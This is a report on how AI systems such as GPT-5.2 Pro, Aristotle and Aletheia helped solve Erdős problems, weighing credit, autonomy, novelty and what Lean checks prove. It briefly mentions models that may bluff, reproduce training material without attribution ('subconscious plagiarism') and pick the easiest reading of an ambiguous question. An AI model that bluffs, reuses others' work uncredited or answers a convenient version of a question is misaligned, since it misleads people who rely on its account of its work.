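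Problem #401 makes the allowance for small primes explicit. It asks whether there is a function f(r), tending to infinity with r, such that a₁!a₂! divides n! × 2ⁿ × 3ⁿ × … × p_rⁿ for infinitely many n with a₁ + a₂ > n + f(r) log n, where p_r is the r-th prime. The triples used for #729 also work here, because n! is short by only order log n copies of each small prime and the additional factor supplies n copies.

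Barreto and a user named Leeham solved #729 with AI on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, according to Sothanaphan. *Problem #401*, from Open-access mathematical research insights, notes that the original wording of #401 was also ambiguous, as it left unclear whether the condition should hold for infinitely many n or for all large n. Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to disprove the version for all large n. If n is one less than a power of the next prime, p_(r+1), the divisibility forces a₁ + a₂ ≤ n + 2p_(r+1), so for a fixed r the gap a₁ + a₂ − n cannot grow with log n.

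## How much of the work the AI did alone

According to Barreto, nobody gave the AI systems a mathematical idea for this proof. People did choose the problem, write the prompts, pass one system's output to the other and decide which version of the question counted. Writers divided the credit differently. Sothanaphan credits a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, "operated by Kevin Barreto". The entry in Google DeepMind's library lists "Barreto and ChatGPT-5.2" as the provers and leaves out Aristotle. The Decoder wrote in a heading that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem "on its own", omitting Tao's qualifier "more or less".

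### From December to 6 January

Barreto and Price met on a Discord server about AI in the summer of 2025. In December, according to Quanta Magazine, they began giving Erdős problems to AI models in batches, so they may have reached #728 by trying many problems rather than singling it out. The Lean proof that Barreto announced on 4 January gave only the partial result. On 5 January, he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could upgrade its informal argument to cover the version of the problem that the forum had by then identified as intended. Aristotle turned the model's new response into the full proof on 6 January.

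The pair had only a partial result on 4 January, the date by which Quanta says they had a solution. Tao is referring to the exchange on 5 January when he mentions "feedback from an initial attempt" in his first sentence.

The upgrade required a new argument that used the factor k!, which the first argument had discarded, so adjusting constants would not have been enough. According to Sothanaphan, Barreto told the model what result it had to reach and left it to find the method.

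### The supposed human observation

Around the time of the second proof, some people believed that GPT-5.2 Pro had relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. A hint to keep k!, for example, would have given the model the main change it needed. Sothanaphan does not record what the supposed observation was or who was said to have made it. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had given the model any such observation. Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, which Sothanaphan says helped cement the consensus.

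Tao could judge better than almost anyone whether a remark in the forum contained an idea that the second proof needed. Unless he had seen the conversation himself, though, he had to rely on Barreto's account of what he had typed. Sothanaphan links to the ChatGPT conversations behind his own write-up, but for the origin of the proof he refers readers to the forum thread.

Barreto had something to gain from the label. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), describes a "somewhat perverse incentive" for mathematicians to overstate what AI contributed to their work, since doing so attracts publicity. But Barreto had been open about his mistakes over #333, and he later played down the result. He is a co-author of Feng and colleagues' case study on the Erdős problems, in which he "stresses that the arguments closely follow prior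 human arguments". He would probably not have volunteered that if he wanted to exaggerate the AI's role.

The case study lists #728 as one of eight Erdős problems that AI had resolved autonomously. Barreto is one of its authors, so it isn't an independent check on what he typed, although Google DeepMind had no commercial reason to exaggerate what an OpenAI model had done. Google DeepMind's own results are more useful evidence. In December, its research agent Aletheia had solved problem #1051, about whether the sum of a certain infinite series is irrational, after receiving only the statement. An AI system could therefore find a proof of roughly this difficulty without a hint, and no hidden human idea is needed to explain #728. Barreto's denial is still the main evidence, but it is believable.

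### Making the problem seem easier

Barreto and Price noticed early on that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to write prompts that suggested otherwise. Barreto described this to Quanta as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

Price also developed a routine for open problems. He asked a chatbot for a solution, then asked a fresh instance of the chatbot to check it. He repeated this until he had something that looked workable. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the results, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could.

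Starting a fresh conversation separates a model's final answer from the reasoning that produced it, and the Google DeepMind team found that this separation can help the model recognise flaws it had overlooked. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Aletheia automates a similar routine, in which one part of the system generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

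Price's routine kept the model working but added no number theory, since a program can do what he did by hand. The misleading prompts are harder to discount as human help, because a system working entirely alone would not need anyone to mislead it about the problem's difficulty. The prompts contain nothing about factorials or carries, but they seem to affect whether the model makes a serious attempt, and two people had to discover this by experiment.

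### Who did which part

| Part of the work | Who did it for #728 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Barreto and Price, from Bloom's list |
| Stating it | Erdős and his co-authors, then Bloom and the forum |
| Finding the idea | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Writing the informal proof | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Repairing the proof and writing it in Lean | Aristotle |
| Checking each step | Lean |
| Deciding whether it answered the intended question | The forum |
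| Looking for an earlier solution | The forum, especially a member called KoishiChan |

Lean's checker is a small conventional program, so neither a person nor an AI model checked the individual steps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question, which is fairly easy for #728. The statement in the Lean file, which a participant in a Hacker News discussion posted, is only eight lines long, and anyone who knows a little Lean can read it without reading the proof.

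A Harmonic employee said in the same discussion that the company's staff write the formal statements by hand when it announces results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Staff then inspect the proofs to make sure these capture the full spirit of the problem. The employee added that, as a rule of thumb, if a problem ought to be hard and the proof is very short, something has probably gone wrong with the statement.

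### Whether selection and feedback count

Arguably, choosing problems and giving feedback are also contributions, and the word "autonomous" hides them. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues report that successes on research problems are rare and that finding them may currently depend on a good intuition for what AI can do.

For #728, the feedback mattered more than the selection, because without the feedback the work would have ended on 4 January with a partial result. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even where a human expert would see that nobody intended it. GPT-5.2 Pro's first answer fits this pattern, though the website's phrase "sufficiently small" made that reading very easy to choose.

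The best reply is that none of this feedback explained how to prove anything. If a referee points out that a paper proves a weaker theorem than its author intended, and the author then proves the stronger one, the referee has helped but has not proved the theorem. Barreto's request on 5 January was this kind of help, and the forum's correction was about the question rather than the method.

This reply is right about the proof but not about the research as a whole, because people worked out what Erdős meant. Quoting Tao's "more or less autonomously" without his remark about the website's community credits the AI systems with work that people did.

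### Problems that people and AI solved together

By contrast, people did contribute to the proof for problem #848. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to N in which multiplying any two members, or a member by itself, and adding 1 always gives a multiple of a square larger than 1. The numbers up to N that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set. For example, 7 × 7 + 1 is 50, which is 2 × 25, and 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, which is 9 × 25. The question is whether any such set can be larger.

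In Bubeck and colleagues' collection, Sawhney and Sellke describe using GPT-5 to help solve a different problem, Erdős #848, when N is large enough. They proved that no set meeting the problem's condition can be larger than the one that follows the expected pattern. They started from partial results that people had posted on Bloom's site. GPT-5 contributed an idea for a key step, about how a single number outside that pattern restricts the rest of the set, but it didn't supply the whole argument.

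More participants shared the work on #1026. In the version that forum members settled on, one picks terms that only rise or only fall from a sequence of distinct positive numbers, and the problem is to find the largest share of the total that one can always obtain. People worked out small cases and guessed that for k² numbers the share is 1/k, so that with nine numbers one can always get a third. Aristotle proved this in Lean. For other lengths, Tao obtained numerical evidence with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good constructions, and another participant noticed a connection with a problem about packing squares. Aristotle's proof was autonomous in much the same sense as the proof of #728, but it was one piece of a solution that people put together.

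In mid-January, Tao described a class of results in which AI tools "provided crucial calculations, or proofs of key steps" to a collaboration. Both problems fit that description. He distinguished these results from difficult papers that people wrote mostly by traditional means, using AI for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures.

Sometimes people write the proof using a strategy from the model. The mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo asked Aletheia about a difficult extension of an inequality on networks. It gave them an outline with the crucial ideas, and they worked out the details, often with simpler proofs of their own. People contributed less to the solution of #728 than in any of these cases, because no part of the argument depended on a person.

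### What "semi-autonomous" means

Google DeepMind called its own project on the Erdős problems "semi-autonomous" because humans evaluated the answers. Its AI, Aletheia, did no less of the mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle did for #728. Feng and colleagues explain in the case study that Aletheia produced answers and discarded the ones its own checker rejected. Human mathematicians then reduced the remaining answers to 27 candidates, and experts examined those for correctness, meaning and novelty. Feng and colleagues still describe individual solutions from the project as autonomous, and report that they left the core mathematical logic unchanged when they rewrote the solutions for publication.

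By the same standard, #728 was also a semi-autonomous project with an autonomous solution. Lean checked the steps of the proof, but people still had to decide whether it answered the right question and whether anyone had published it before. "Semi-autonomous" describes the whole project and "autonomous" only the solution, so a headline that compares the two labels directly will mislead.

### Scales of autonomy

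*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes a scale to prevent this sort of confusion, inspired by the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Level H**, primarily human: people produce the core mathematics, and AI does minor work such as literature searches or routine proofs. A result also belongs here if talking to a model merely inspired someone.
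- **Level C**, collaboration: people and AI both contribute something essential.
- **Level A**, essentially autonomous: AI produces all the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

The paper does not grade #728, but #728 belongs at Level A by these definitions. The paper assigns that level to its own Erdős solutions even though people had corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them, whereas Aristotle made the repairs for #728.

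A follow-up prompt does not rule out Level A either. One of the paper's Level A examples is a calculation of "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry. A person asked Aletheia about one family of cases and, after a correct answer, asked about two more families in turn. Barreto's second prompt was similar, except that it was a correction, because the AI had answered the wrong version of the question. The definition concerns the core mathematical content, and the correction added nothing to the proof, though one could call it essential because the result depended on it.

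More human work would have lowered the grade, as it did for the sequel to #1051. After Aletheia had solved the original problem, mathematicians including Barreto proved a more general version and asked the model Gemini Deep Think to generalize it further. The model proposed a generalization with only a rough justification, and the mathematicians then weakened one of the assumptions, completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result was the best possible. The authors place this work at Level C.

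A separate scale, from 0 to 4, measures mathematical significance. Level 0 is for results suitable as contest problems or student exercises, and Level 1 is for new results that fall short of a professional research paper. #1051 is at Level 1, and #728 seems to belong there too, given how closely its proof follows Pomerance's earlier work, although a strict judge could choose Level 0. This choice doesn't affect the autonomy grade, because a model can find an easy proof alone.

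The paper also suggests publishing a "human-AI interaction card" with each result. The card would list in order what people asked and what the AI returned, and the most important raw prompts and outputs would be made public. A card for #728 would have only a few lines, and it would have settled the dispute over the supposed observation much better than Tao's assurance could.

Other scales divide the levels differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI, the highest level is "AI as Research Associate". At that level a person still provides the question and outlines a plan, then checks the results and confirms they are original. GPT-5.2 Pro needed less direction than this, since nobody is known to have given it a plan, but its task was much narrower than the long series of experiments the guide covers.

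*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) discusses more demanding notions of autonomy. In one, an AI makes discoveries that it finds interesting and important, whether or not people care about them. In another, a hypothetical system called "MathZero" receives only the foundations of mathematics and has to rediscover the rest. The solution to #728 meets neither standard, because people chose the question and the model had learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

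A test designed in advance can at least rule out human help during the attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives every AI model the same 68 open Erdős problems, selected by Bloom, and a budget of $300 per problem. The model must autonomously prove or disprove each statement in Lean. If such a test had included #728 in its intended form, a proof for small C would have counted as a failure, and Barreto could not have asked for a better one.

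## Whether the solution was new

Tao hedged his statement about earlier literature because mathematicians may already know a proof that an AI system finds without help.

"New" could mean any of four things here:

- Nobody had answered Erdős's question.
- Nobody had published the result, even in a paper about something else.
- Nobody had used the method.
- The model did not take the proof, or its main idea, from a text it had seen.

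A solution can be new in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a 1981 paper settled problem #1089 in an offhand remark, but nobody had offered the result as an answer to the problem. According to Feng and colleagues, the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem.

### The searches

An AI literature review of 15 December 2025, three weeks before the proof, found no solution to #728. The wording on Bloom's site was still vague, so there was no clear statement to search for, and the review is only weak evidence that no earlier solution existed.

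The forum member KoishiChan searched again for an earlier solution in January, after Aristotle produced the full proof. Sothanaphan writes that KoishiChan had been "highly successful" at finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but this time found none. He adds that nobody can rule one out.

The searches found some closely related results. One was Erdős's older result about the simpler quotient n!/(a!b!), which goes back to a problem he set in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968. The published solutions to that problem give gaps of only a small multiple of log n, whereas #728 requires any multiple.

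More recent papers went in other directions. Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin studied how often n, or a power of n, divides C(2n, n). Bloom and Ernie Croot wrote in 2025 about numbers that produce few carries when doubled in several bases, whereas #728 needs numbers that produce many. Because Bloom, who owns the website, works on neighbouring questions, he is less likely to have overlooked a published solution here than in a field far from his own.

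Pomerance, who wrote the paper closest to the AI proof, provides better evidence that the result was new. On 11 January he suggested extending his own argument to cover it. He then wrote out the extension, and a later version of his note has the layout of the journal *Integers*. He is unlikely to have done this work if he knew the theorem was already in print.

### Solutions that turned out to be old

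An expert or even a whole forum can still miss an earlier result. By the end of January, people had found earlier solutions to at least five Erdős problems for which someone had announced a new solution involving AI.

Erdős problem #333 concerns sums of sets of integers. Barreto claimed a solution on Christmas morning, but the claim stood for only a few hours because a solution had already been published. Google DeepMind's team had known this since early December, when Aletheia found the published solution while working through the open problems. The team was withholding its results until it had checked them all, so Barreto had no way of knowing about the finding.

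The published solution to #897 was essentially identical to the new one. Feng and colleagues also list #1026, which people and AI had worked on together, among the problems whose solutions turned out to be redundant.

The earlier source for #397 was a school competition. The problem asks whether a certain equation involving central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2n, n), has infinitely many solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reports that Neel Somani gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro, that Aristotle formalized the resulting proof, and that Tao accepted it. Somebody later noticed that #397 was a variant of a 2012 problem from a test China used to choose its International Mathematical Olympiad team. A careful search of research journals could easily have missed that problem. Aletheia had also found the same simple counterexample before GPT-5.2 Pro did.

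#### Problem #281

The most instructive case is #281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. It starts with an infinite list of divisors. For each divisor, one chooses a remainder and strikes out every whole number that leaves that remainder. Erdős and Graham assumed that the numbers left over make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers, whatever remainders one chooses. They asked whether some finite part of the list is then enough to leave less than, say, 1 per cent, again whatever remainders one chooses.

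In January, Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro that the answer is yes. The proof used ideas from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over a long time. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

KoishiChan then found that two old theorems together gave the answer. C. A. Rogers had proved that, for a given finite list of divisors, the share left over is largest when every chosen remainder is 0. With the divisors 2 and 4, for instance, striking out the multiples of either leaves half of all whole numbers, while striking out the multiples of 2 and the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 leaves only a quarter. So it is enough to consider multiples, which Harold Davenport and Erdős had dealt with in 1936.

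Rogers never published his theorem. It appeared in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who credited him in a footnote, and the theorem was hardly ever cited. Erdős seems not to have thought of it when he posed #281, although he had co-written the 1936 paper that supplied the rest of the solution. Pomerance, Ford, Konyagin and two colleagues did not know of it when they wrote a 2007 paper on a related problem. Because Pomerance had missed a relevant theorem before, his evidence about #728 is weaker.

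Tao confirmed that the AI proof of #281 was "rather different" from the older one and remarked that Erdős and Graham would not instinctively have used its main tools. The proof was apparently new even though the result was not, which is roughly the reverse of #728. Feng and colleagues still include #281 in their list of eight autonomous solutions and note that the AI's argument is distinct.

#### How far this counts against #728

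In Google DeepMind's own project, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts investigated further. All of the reductions came from checking the literature rather than from finding mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

They say that mathematicians now very rarely duplicate published results in this way. They say it happens so often with AI and Erdős problems because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. They even think it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI results that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but had not thought them important enough to publish.

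Someone could well have proved #728 earlier without publishing it. In 1975, Erdős and his co-authors left out proofs of similar results because they thought them simple, and in 2015 Pomerance only briefly indicated how to extend one of his. But nobody can check whether an unpublished proof ever existed. Mathematicians normally credit the person who makes a result public, and by that standard the AI solution would still be new even if someone had proved it privately before.

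The solution to #728 was probably new in print, and the passage of time adds to the evidence. The claim about #333 failed within hours, and an older route to #281 emerged soon after the announcement. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine still reported no earlier proof of #728, although the problem had received far more attention in the previous seven months than in the fifty years before.

### A question that was one day old

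Being the first to answer #728 was less of an achievement than it sounds, because the corrected question was only about a day old and no mathematician had tried and failed to solve that precise version.

The original question had been in print since 1975, and anyone interested could have repaired it. Pomerance's 2015 paper cites the 1975 paper for its theorem about avoiding two odd primes, and at the end recommends it to readers who want more problems about binomial coefficients. A reader who followed this advice would have had both the question and most of the method for solving it.

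As far as anyone knows, no reader had connected the two. This suggests that people weren't interested in the question, but it's weak evidence of how hard the question was. GPT-5.2 Pro was probably the first to answer it, though few others had tried.

### Pomerance's 2015 paper

The method was not new. Pomerance started from what he calls a "naive question": n + 1 always divides C(2n, n), so is there any other k for which n + k always does?

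No integer k except 1 makes n + k divide C(2n, n) for every positive integer n. For k = 2, the division fails whenever n is two less than a power of 2. When n = 6, for instance, 8 does not divide 924. But Pomerance proved that for each fixed positive k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. He also proved that for any fixed k ≥ 0, n − k divides C(2n, n) for fewer than a third of all n. He described these results as "not particularly deep", though apparently new.

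After the proof, he remarks that one can easily adapt it to show that the whole product (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + k) divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. He adds that k may grow with n, as long as it does not grow too quickly, but he does not work out how quickly it may grow.

Sothanaphan names two main differences between this paper and the AI proof. The AI proof lets k grow in proportion to log n, while Pomerance's theorem keeps k fixed. It also shows that C(2m, m) is divisible by the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k), while Pomerance's theorem is about divisibility by the single number n + k.

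Both differences are real, but Pomerance's remarks about the product and about growing k already partly cover them. His paper lacks the lemma that k! cancels most of the small primes in the product.

His estimates, in fact, were already strong enough for #728. He considered the numbers n up to some large x and bounded how many of them produce too few carries for some prime below 2k. As a share of x, the bound is

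6k² / x^(1/(5 log 2k)).

Pomerance needed this only for a fixed k. The numerator then stays the same while the denominator grows, so the share tends to zero. If k is instead C log x, for any constant C, the numerator grows like (log x)². The denominator becomes

exp(log x / (5 log(2C log x))),

which eventually exceeds every power of log x, so the share still tends to zero.

His other estimate, for numbers divisible by unusually high prime powers, can be adapted in the same way. It originally covered only n + k. Applying it to each of n + 1, …, n + k multiplies the bound by k, which is too small a factor to matter.

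The estimates published in 2015 and a lemma that takes a few lines to prove are therefore enough to solve #728. Finding the lemma and seeing where to use it still took some mathematical skill. A number theorist with Pomerance's paper and the corrected question could probably have done it in an afternoon.

### Pomerance's note and Tao's edit

The first version of Pomerance's note on what the 2015 method could do is dated 27 January. Its theorem about C(m + k, k) gives the triples that #728 requires, with gaps of any fixed multiple of log n and much larger gaps too. For the step that guarantees enough carries, he writes that he follows a lemma from his earlier paper "with some improvements".

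He does not claim priority. In the note, he writes only that the theorems "may be of interest" in connection with recent work on an Erdős problem using AI, and he invites readers to compare Sothanaphan's write-up. He also thanks Tao, Sothanaphan and Alexeev for comments and corrections.

The note shows that the old method was enough to solve #728, but not that Pomerance would have solved it unprompted. People had asked him about an existing proof, and he may have read it before he suggested the same lemma. The estimates from 2015 are better evidence of how close he already was, because nobody could have adjusted them after seeing the proof.

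On 5 March 2026, Tao updated the last post in his thread. He wrote that, in the days after his posts, people had discovered that the AI's methods were very similar to those of a "2014 paper of Pomerance" (which appeared in 2015). He also acknowledged Pomerance's note and its solution to #728, but wrote that the AI solution was still "the first to explicitly address this problem", in part because the original wording had allowed trivial solutions.

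In his original post in January, Tao said that people already knew of similar results with similar proofs. He conceded more in his March edit, accepting that an existing method could produce this very result. His remaining claim is narrower but safer, because the AI solution may still be the first offered as an answer to Erdős's question even if the theorem turns out to be a special case of a result in an old paper.

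The edit is consistent with Tao's original assessment of the method, since he had already described the AI results as using existing methods. He was more impressed by the method in a later case, #1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Price obtained a solution to it from an AI model in spring 2026. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that everyone who had worked on #1196 began with a "standard sequence of moves". The model's solution used an entirely different approach, with a formula that was well known in related areas. The AI solution to #728 used the same approach Pomerance had already taken.

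### What the model may have read

Whether GPT-5.2 Pro got the idea from Pomerance is much harder to establish. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for cases in which an AI reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source. They raise it because four problems that Aletheia solved correctly in their own work, including #397 and #1089, turned out to have earlier solutions. The team read the records of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken its answers directly from the published ones.

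The records showed no copying, but the model might still have drawn indirectly on an existing solution, either by absorbing it in training or by learning it from another text that used it.

Nobody has found an earlier complete proof of #728 that GPT-5.2 Pro could have reproduced, but it could easily have learned the method from existing texts. Pomerance's paper appeared in the widely read *American Mathematical Monthly*, and a copy is on his department's website.

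In a paper with Feng and colleagues, Barreto writes that the model's solutions to #728, #729 and #401 "appear inspired by previous work of Pomerance". The word "inspired" suggests that the model used Pomerance's work, but the paper's only evidence is that the arguments are similar.

Pomerance developed his method from a short proof that n + 1 divides C(2n, n), using Kummer's theorem and elementary counting. All of this is standard material, and a model trained on it might have arrived at a similar argument without drawing on his work.

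The failed attempt of 4 January is weak evidence about whether the solution was new. GPT-5.2 Pro had discarded k!, which reduced the problem to the kind of divisibility that the solutions from 1968 and Pomerance's remark about products already covered. It may have started from a familiar argument and changed it only when Barreto asked for more, or it may simply have overlooked the factor's importance, as a person might.

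GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to #205, another of Barreto's problems, resembles a heuristic argument that van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion on Bloom's site. Such a comment might have reached a model through training or the web, but a search of published papers would not find it.

Nobody would have objected if a mathematician had solved #728 by extending Pomerance's method, provided they cited him. People had to supply the citations for the AI proof. KoishiChan and Tao looked for related papers, and Sothanaphan described them in his write-up. Feng and colleagues argue that only humans can take responsibility for correct attribution, and that people should therefore always author mathematics papers, even when AI has produced all the mathematics.

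OpenAI has not published GPT-5.2 Pro's training data. Inspecting the data might show whether they included Pomerance's paper, but not whether the model relied on the paper when it wrote the proof.

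## Why Tao found the rewriting more interesting than the solution

Sothanaphan's write-up, which supplied citations for the AI proof, was one of several texts that people made from that proof, with AI doing much of the writing. Tao announced the solution in his first post, then wrote that he found "the emerging AI-powered capability to rapidly write and rewrite expositions" "more interesting than the solution itself". An exposition is a written explanation of a proof for human readers.

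Tao said that he found the rewriting more interesting than the solution, which was to a minor problem. The Decoder's heading, "The real win is speed, not the solution itself", made a broader claim. Tao did not say that speed was the real achievement, or that the process of doing mathematics matters more than its results. In his last post he added that people can now rewrite a text quickly even if they did not come up with the argument, which is a different point from speed. He later added a note saying that people had quoted parts of the thread out of context, and referred readers to the caveats on his wiki.

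### The versions of the proof

Within about three weeks, the argument for the intended problem went through at least six versions:

| Date in January 2026 | Version | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Informal argument | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 6th | Formal proof in Lean | Aristotle, working from the informal argument |
| 6th | Simplified formal proof in Lean | Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on its own proof |
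| By the 10th | Drafts in ordinary prose | Sothanaphan and other forum members, with AI tools |
| By about the 20th | Third version of the paper | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT |
| 27th | Later version of the paper, with appendices | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT |

The date for the third version comes from Jose_A_Alonso, who shared it on Mastodon.

Sothanaphan and ChatGPT wrote their prose proof from Alexeev's simplified Lean file rather than from GPT-5.2 Pro's text. This makes sense because Lean had checked the file, whereas the original text contained errors that Aristotle had repaired while translating it into Lean.

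Sothanaphan writes that ChatGPT "penned" a large fraction of the words. He says he checked everything by hand, about as carefully as he would want before submitting his own work to a journal. He also substantially rewrote various parts himself, so none of the drafts in his published ChatGPT conversation is the final text.

Unlike a Lean file, the version of 27 January has a survey of related papers and two graphs comparing the factors needed with the carries available, for the primes 2 and 13. It also sums up the two conditions on m as "carry-rich but spike-free". The Lean file spreads the same idea over lemmas with names like "lemma_bad_carries_bound", and a reader would have to work out that these belong together.

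According to The Decoder, Tao described in his thread how several forum members used different AI tools to put the formal proof into plain language, fill in gaps and connect it with existing research. He found one of the resulting texts "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though readable enough for him to follow the core ideas. After a few more rounds of rewriting, he judged the text to be "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper".

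Tao wrote this by 10 January, four days after the formal proof, so he was not judging the end-of-month version of the paper. He was judging only the writing, and a proof can be written to the standard of a research paper even if its result would not justify one.

### Tao's argument

In his last post, Tao explained why he thought this could change how mathematicians write. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

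- Producing even one readable paper takes a great deal of time.
- Authors therefore keep their revisions local. They may replace the proof of a lemma when a referee objects, but they avoid reworking the whole paper, because this is laborious and can easily introduce new errors.
- AI can now write and modify mathematical text reasonably well.
- Proof assistants such as Lean can verify the informal arguments that AI produces.
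- A proof can therefore have many write-ups. Authors would hold one "official" paper to the highest standard of writing, and looser, partly AI-generated versions could accompany it for readers who want more or less rigour.

For #728, a student might want a version that explains carrying from the beginning, with examples in base 3. A number theorist might prefer one page that assumes Kummer's theorem and covers only what must be added to Pomerance's 2015 paper. Few authors would write both, since each has a small audience, but someone with a chatbot could ask for either.

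The history of #728 supports Tao's point about the effort of writing, since neither Erdős and his co-authors in 1975 nor Pomerance in 2015 thought it worth the trouble to write out arguments they considered easy.

It is less clear that AI makes exposition easy. It produces text quickly, but someone still has to read it. Sothanaphan's paper took about three weeks to reach its version of 27 January, although much of that time went into new results and literature that appeared in the meantime. Problem #1196, the question about sets in which no number divides another, shows how much work can remain. Scientific American reports that the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman called ChatGPT's raw text for its solution "actually quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof.

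### Whether a Lean check covers the prose

The part of Tao's argument about verification needs the most care. Lean checks a Lean file, not the paper, so the check is unaffected when an author or a chatbot changes the paper's prose. Even when the formal statement is the right one, the check establishes only that the theorem is true, not that a particular explanation of it is right.

Sothanaphan tried to match his paper to the Lean file by hand. A table in the paper lists each of its 14 lemmas beside the corresponding part of the file. The match is often loose. One lemma has its own counterpart, but another appears inside the proof of a larger lemma, and the conversion from factorials to binomial coefficients is just a rewriting step.

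The paper departs from the Lean proof in one step. Both require a count of the values of m between M and 2M that leave certain remainders when divided by some number Q. The Lean file then uses a separate lemma to convert this count into a share of the whole range, while Sothanaphan works with the count directly. He discloses the change and it is harmless, but Lean never checked the shorter route, so a human reader has to confirm that it works.

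The table also doesn't cover the appendices, which derive the improved constant √(log 2) and the general theorem behind #729 and #401. Sothanaphan writes that ChatGPT drafted the work on the constant and that he edited and checked it. His check may well be enough, especially as the constants agree with Pomerance's. But a reader who has heard that the proof of #728 "was checked in Lean" could easily assume that the whole paper was.

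Three mathematicians found in March that a successful translation into Lean doesn't guarantee that the prose is sound, so having a system like Aristotle translate each new version again would not be enough to check it.

### The gap that Aristotle repaired

Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) solved problem #650 in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*. The problem is to find how many of m different positive whole numbers can always be paired with multiples of themselves in an interval twice as long as the largest number, using no multiple twice. Erdős and János Surányi proved in 1959 that the answer is at least √m, and Erdős and John Selfridge later showed that it is at most about 2√m. The new paper shows that for m ≥ 4 it is exactly 2√m, rounded up.

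GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the strategy. To show that one can always make this many pairs, the proof cuts the interval in half and assigns each number a two multiples: its last multiple in the left half and its next one, which falls in the right half. These differ by a, so no two numbers receive the same two multiples. If S of the numbers have L multiples between them on the left and R on the right, then S is at most L × R, so L + R is at least 2√S. A generalization of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about pairing things off, then guarantees enough pairs.

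This assignment fails when the interval starts at a multiple of the largest number. The midpoint is then also a multiple of the largest number, and the proof assigns it to that number. Smaller numbers that divide the midpoint need other multiples, which may already be assigned. Suppose the largest number is 15 and the interval runs from 0 to 30, so the midpoint is 15. The proof assigns 12 and 18 to 6. The midpoint is a multiple of 3 but is already assigned to 15, and the next nearest multiples of 3 are also 12 and 18. If these were assigned to 3 as well, they would no longer identify a single number, and the counting argument would fail.

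GPT-5.4 Pro's draft contained a mistake of this kind, since its rule for the special case could assign the same two multiples to different numbers. But Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof from it. Van Doorn and colleagues noticed the gap in the draft only afterwards. It worried them, and it also confused them because Lean had already accepted the proof. They had to translate the 1,116-line Lean file back into ordinary language to find out what had happened. Aristotle had detected the gap and replaced the faulty rule with one that works. In the example above, the new rule gives 3 the multiples 9 and 21.

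Lean verified the theorem, but the draft's explanation of the proof was wrong. If the team had published the draft alongside the Lean file, the computer check would have seemed to confirm that explanation too. The better a system is at repairing arguments as it formalizes them, the less readers can infer about the original text from a successful formalization.

Translating the Lean proof back into prose, as Sothanaphan did and as van Doorn and colleagues eventually had to do, avoids inheriting the first draft's mistakes but can introduce new ones, because Lean does not check the translation. Van Doorn and colleagues wrote the final text entirely themselves and cut the proofs to about half their original length. They put a tick beside every statement that has a formal proof, but readers must still judge the printed argument because the tick applies only to the statement.

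Tao's claim about proof assistants holds in a weaker form. A Lean proof makes large revisions safer because the author knows that the theorem is true and has a correct proof to return to, but someone still has to read the revised text. The companion versions Tao had in mind would be useful to readers who want to understand why a result holds and can spot a bad step, but readers who cannot spot one have no guarantee that the explanation is right.

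### Who should write the official paper

Tao still preferred people to write most of the essential parts of the official paper on #728, although he could see a case for leaving routine proofs to some combination of AI-generated text and Lean code. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind were stricter about authorship, arguing that only people can take responsibility for a paper.

Sothanaphan's paper meets the demand for responsibility better than it meets Tao's preference. ChatGPT wrote much of it, but a named person checked it, vouched for it and asked readers to send corrections, so it seems a person can be accountable for a paper without choosing every word.

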